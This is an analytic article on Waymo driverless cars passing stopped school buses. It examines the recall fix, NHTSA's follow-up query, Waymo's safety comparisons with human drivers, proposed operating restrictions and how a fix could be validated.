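The weather was clear and the road was dry, so bad conditions probably didn't cause the assistant's mistake. The NTSB was still investigating when it published its preliminary report on 3 March 2026, and the report didn't explain the mistake. The images might have been poor, or the assistant might have looked between two flashes. Other drivers passing the bus might also have led the assistant to think it wasn't loading.

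The November fix changed what the software did after it recognised a bus with active signals, so it couldn't prevent a failure in which a person told the car that the signals were off. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the assistants and their screens are part of the system that decides when the car moves.

The harm also depended on how much weight the car gave to one answer from an assistant. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time. If the car estimates a 50% probability that the signals are active, a "No" lowers it to 2%. If the estimate starts at 90%, a "No" lowers it only to about 16%, which is far too high a risk to drive on. The NTSB doesn't give the car's actual estimate. But waiting when the signals are off delays the car by a few seconds, while moving when they are on could kill a child, so it would make sense for the car to wait for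 a second answer or a change in what its cameras detect.

Two days later, the district reported another Waymo car passing a bus, this time on a route for students with special needs.

### The regulator's query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the investigation that began with the Atlanta incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The total number of incidents is hidden.

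Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). The query has not yet produced a conclusion about the fix or the later incidents.

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, which shows that the cars kept passing buses, but the fix may still have reduced how often they did. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 13 weeks between the start of the school year and the fix, or about 1.5 a week. If the fix halved that rate, the later incidents would outnumber the earlier ones after 27 more weeks of school. If the fleet also grew, this would take fewer weeks.

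This is harder to reconcile with Waymo's reply. If citations stopped in March, there were at most about 15 weeks of school between the fix and the last citation. For most of the incidents to fall in that period, the cars must have kept passing buses about as often as before. Otherwise, NHTSA must have counted incidents that didn't lead to a citation, perhaps from Waymo's own recordings, and some of these may have happened after March. The published total and dates would show which explanation is right.

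The early counts from Austin are too small to show whether violations became less frequent. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and 24 by mid-January. Allowing for holidays, the rate fell from about 1.5 per school week to about one. With so few events, the true change could be anything from a drop of about 75% to a rise of about 80%.

Waymo's record since March is better evidence. Its Austin cars got no citations from April to early November, a period with about 19 weeks of school. At the earlier rate of one a week, the chance of that would be far below one in a million. So unless the cameras or the issuing of citations changed, something worked in Austin. It may have been a later software update, better remote assistance, or a decision to keep cars away from buses. Waymo doesn't specify which in its brief statement.

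### How much of the problem was local

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, so the cars could have learned this rule in any American city. The Austin case was therefore not a failure of local calibration, in which a general policy meets an unfamiliar rule.

The failures also happened outside Austin. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine by late January. Waymo's explanation also involves software that it installed across its driverless fleet. If that explanation is right, further training on Austin's streets alone would have been the wrong repair, because it would have left the same fault in cars elsewhere.

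In 2024 Austin's school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally. If a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in a city without bus cameras, there would usually be no public evidence unless someone happened to film it. Austin's high count may therefore be due more to the district's close monitoring than to how the cars drove there.

Some local factors could still have made the failures more common. On a five-lane road without a divider, oncoming cars are far from the bus they have to stop for. Bus makes and drivers' habits also vary between districts. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers ignored the same bus, and their behaviour could mislead a car that uses nearby traffic to interpret a scene.

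In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo whether its cars' approach to school buses differed between places, and if so why. It also asked how many stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered. With those numbers, NHTSA could compare the rate of failures per bus in Austin with the rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Similar rates everywhere would point to a general fault, but only if Waymo had searched its own recordings as carefully in the cities without bus cameras.

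### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the cars in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), saying that the November updates had made them better than human drivers around school buses and that they have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. In January, he said the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

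The pedestrian figure is a good reason to want these cars on the road, but a fleet could have an excellent record at ordinary crossings and still be worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent driver in each situation. That standard is stricter than beating the average driver overall, and it is reasonable when the law is clear and the correct action is to stay still.

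The district responds that people learn from a ticket. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, it said that about 98% of the drivers it cites don't get a second citation. Waymo had received 24 citations by then.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The district had issued about 7,000 citations, and Koopman estimates that about 1% of local drivers had received one. At that rate, about 99% of drivers with one citation would avoid a second even if the fine had no effect on them. A fall in total violations would be better evidence that tickets work. Hafezizadeh reported a fall from 10,000–12,000 violations a year before the camera programme to a little over 7,000, but the district's police seem to use the 7,000 figure for a single semester. If they are right, annual violations may not have fallen.

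The district's argument is stronger when it treats the whole fleet as one driver, because all the cars run much the same software and a fault in one is probably a fault in the others. After the first few citations, Waymo had a warning that applied to every car it operated, whereas a ticket given to one resident is a warning only to that resident.

Koopman also compares violations per vehicle. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations come to 12 per 100 cars, against about one per 100 human drivers. Robotaxis also drive more, because they work most of the day. NHTSA put Waymo's fleet at roughly 2,000 vehicles covering two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each, while a typical American car covers a little over 200. Adjusting for mileage shrinks the gap from about twelvefold to between two- and threefold. Adjusting for the miles private cars drive on freeways, where they don't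 meet stopped buses, would shrink it further.

The available numbers therefore don't show that Waymo's cars were better than human drivers around school buses in late 2025, or how much worse they were. Both sides needed to know how often cars met a bus with its signals on. Peña's "thousands" of weekly encounters may include moving or parked buses, which don't test whether a car will stop.

### Keeping the cars away from buses

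In its letter of 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had stopped (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request.

The request was expensive because it covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo could also argue that its customers would instead travel in cars driven by people, who also pass stopped school buses. That argument depends on the unproven claim that its cars handled stopped school buses better than people did.

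Koopman suggests two easier options, which are to avoid school bus stops when buses are scheduled to be there, or to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The second would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a broken-down bus until a remote assistant stepped in. That drawback would be small, and the rule would work even when the detector misread the lights. Koopman also suggests putting safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses until Waymo has a reliable fix.

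Waymo has restricted its cars in other cases. It narrowed their operating scope within a day of the April 2026 flood. Waymo (2026) also told the regulator that, after problems around construction zones on freeways, it limited freeway driving until it had found and addressed the causes. It said it began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo may have treated the school bus case differently because a freeway ban is easy to apply, while school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city. It is still hard to see why entering a closed lane justified a restriction when repeatedly passing children at a bus stop didn't.

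Slowing down near schools would also help in situations that don't involve buses. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. Blad quotes a statement that Waymo posted on its website five days later, which said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

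Even if the model is right, the car could have done better by approaching more slowly. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance, and here it fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped in time. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, which concerns local settings as much as reaction speed.

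### A test that could have shown the fix worked

Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" before the rollout but doesn't describe it. A convincing test would have started by rebuilding each recorded violation in a closed-loop simulator and running the old and new software on it. The old software should drive past the bus, as it did on the street. If it stops, the simulator is missing whatever caused the failure, and a good result for the new software is little evidence that the fix works. The test would also have shown early whether the August release explained all the Austin videos or only some.

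The next step would be a test on a closed road with real buses and the conditions missing from the car park: other cars overtaking, the bus appearing at different distances and from side streets, and dummies moving out in front of it. The remote assistants should take part from their usual desks, without knowing which questions belong to the test. Otherwise, they would probably be more careful than usual.

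Only driving on public roads can then show how rare the remaining failures are. By the rule of three, showing that a car passes fewer than one bus in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If Waymo's whole fleet met 1,000 buses with active signals each week, that would take three weeks. Austin's 200 cars, about one-fifteenth of the fleet, would need 45 weeks, longer than a school year. Pooling data from all the cities is reasonable here because they share the software and the duty to stop, as long as engineers also check whether any city is doing worse than the rest.

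In practice, the first violation after 17 November would have ended the test. A single failure would show that the fault, or another like it, was still there, though not whether the cars had improved. Engineers would then have to find the cause and restart the count from zero.

Someone outside the company should help with the count. Citations record only failures, but footage from the bus cameras could also show vehicles that stop. If the district reviewed a random sample of stops and counted the vehicles that waited and those that passed, it could compare the failure rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers at the same stops and hours, which would test Peña's claim directly. Waymo could check its own recordings against the same footage to learn how many violations its monitoring misses, then use that figure to correct its counts in cities where the buses have no cameras.
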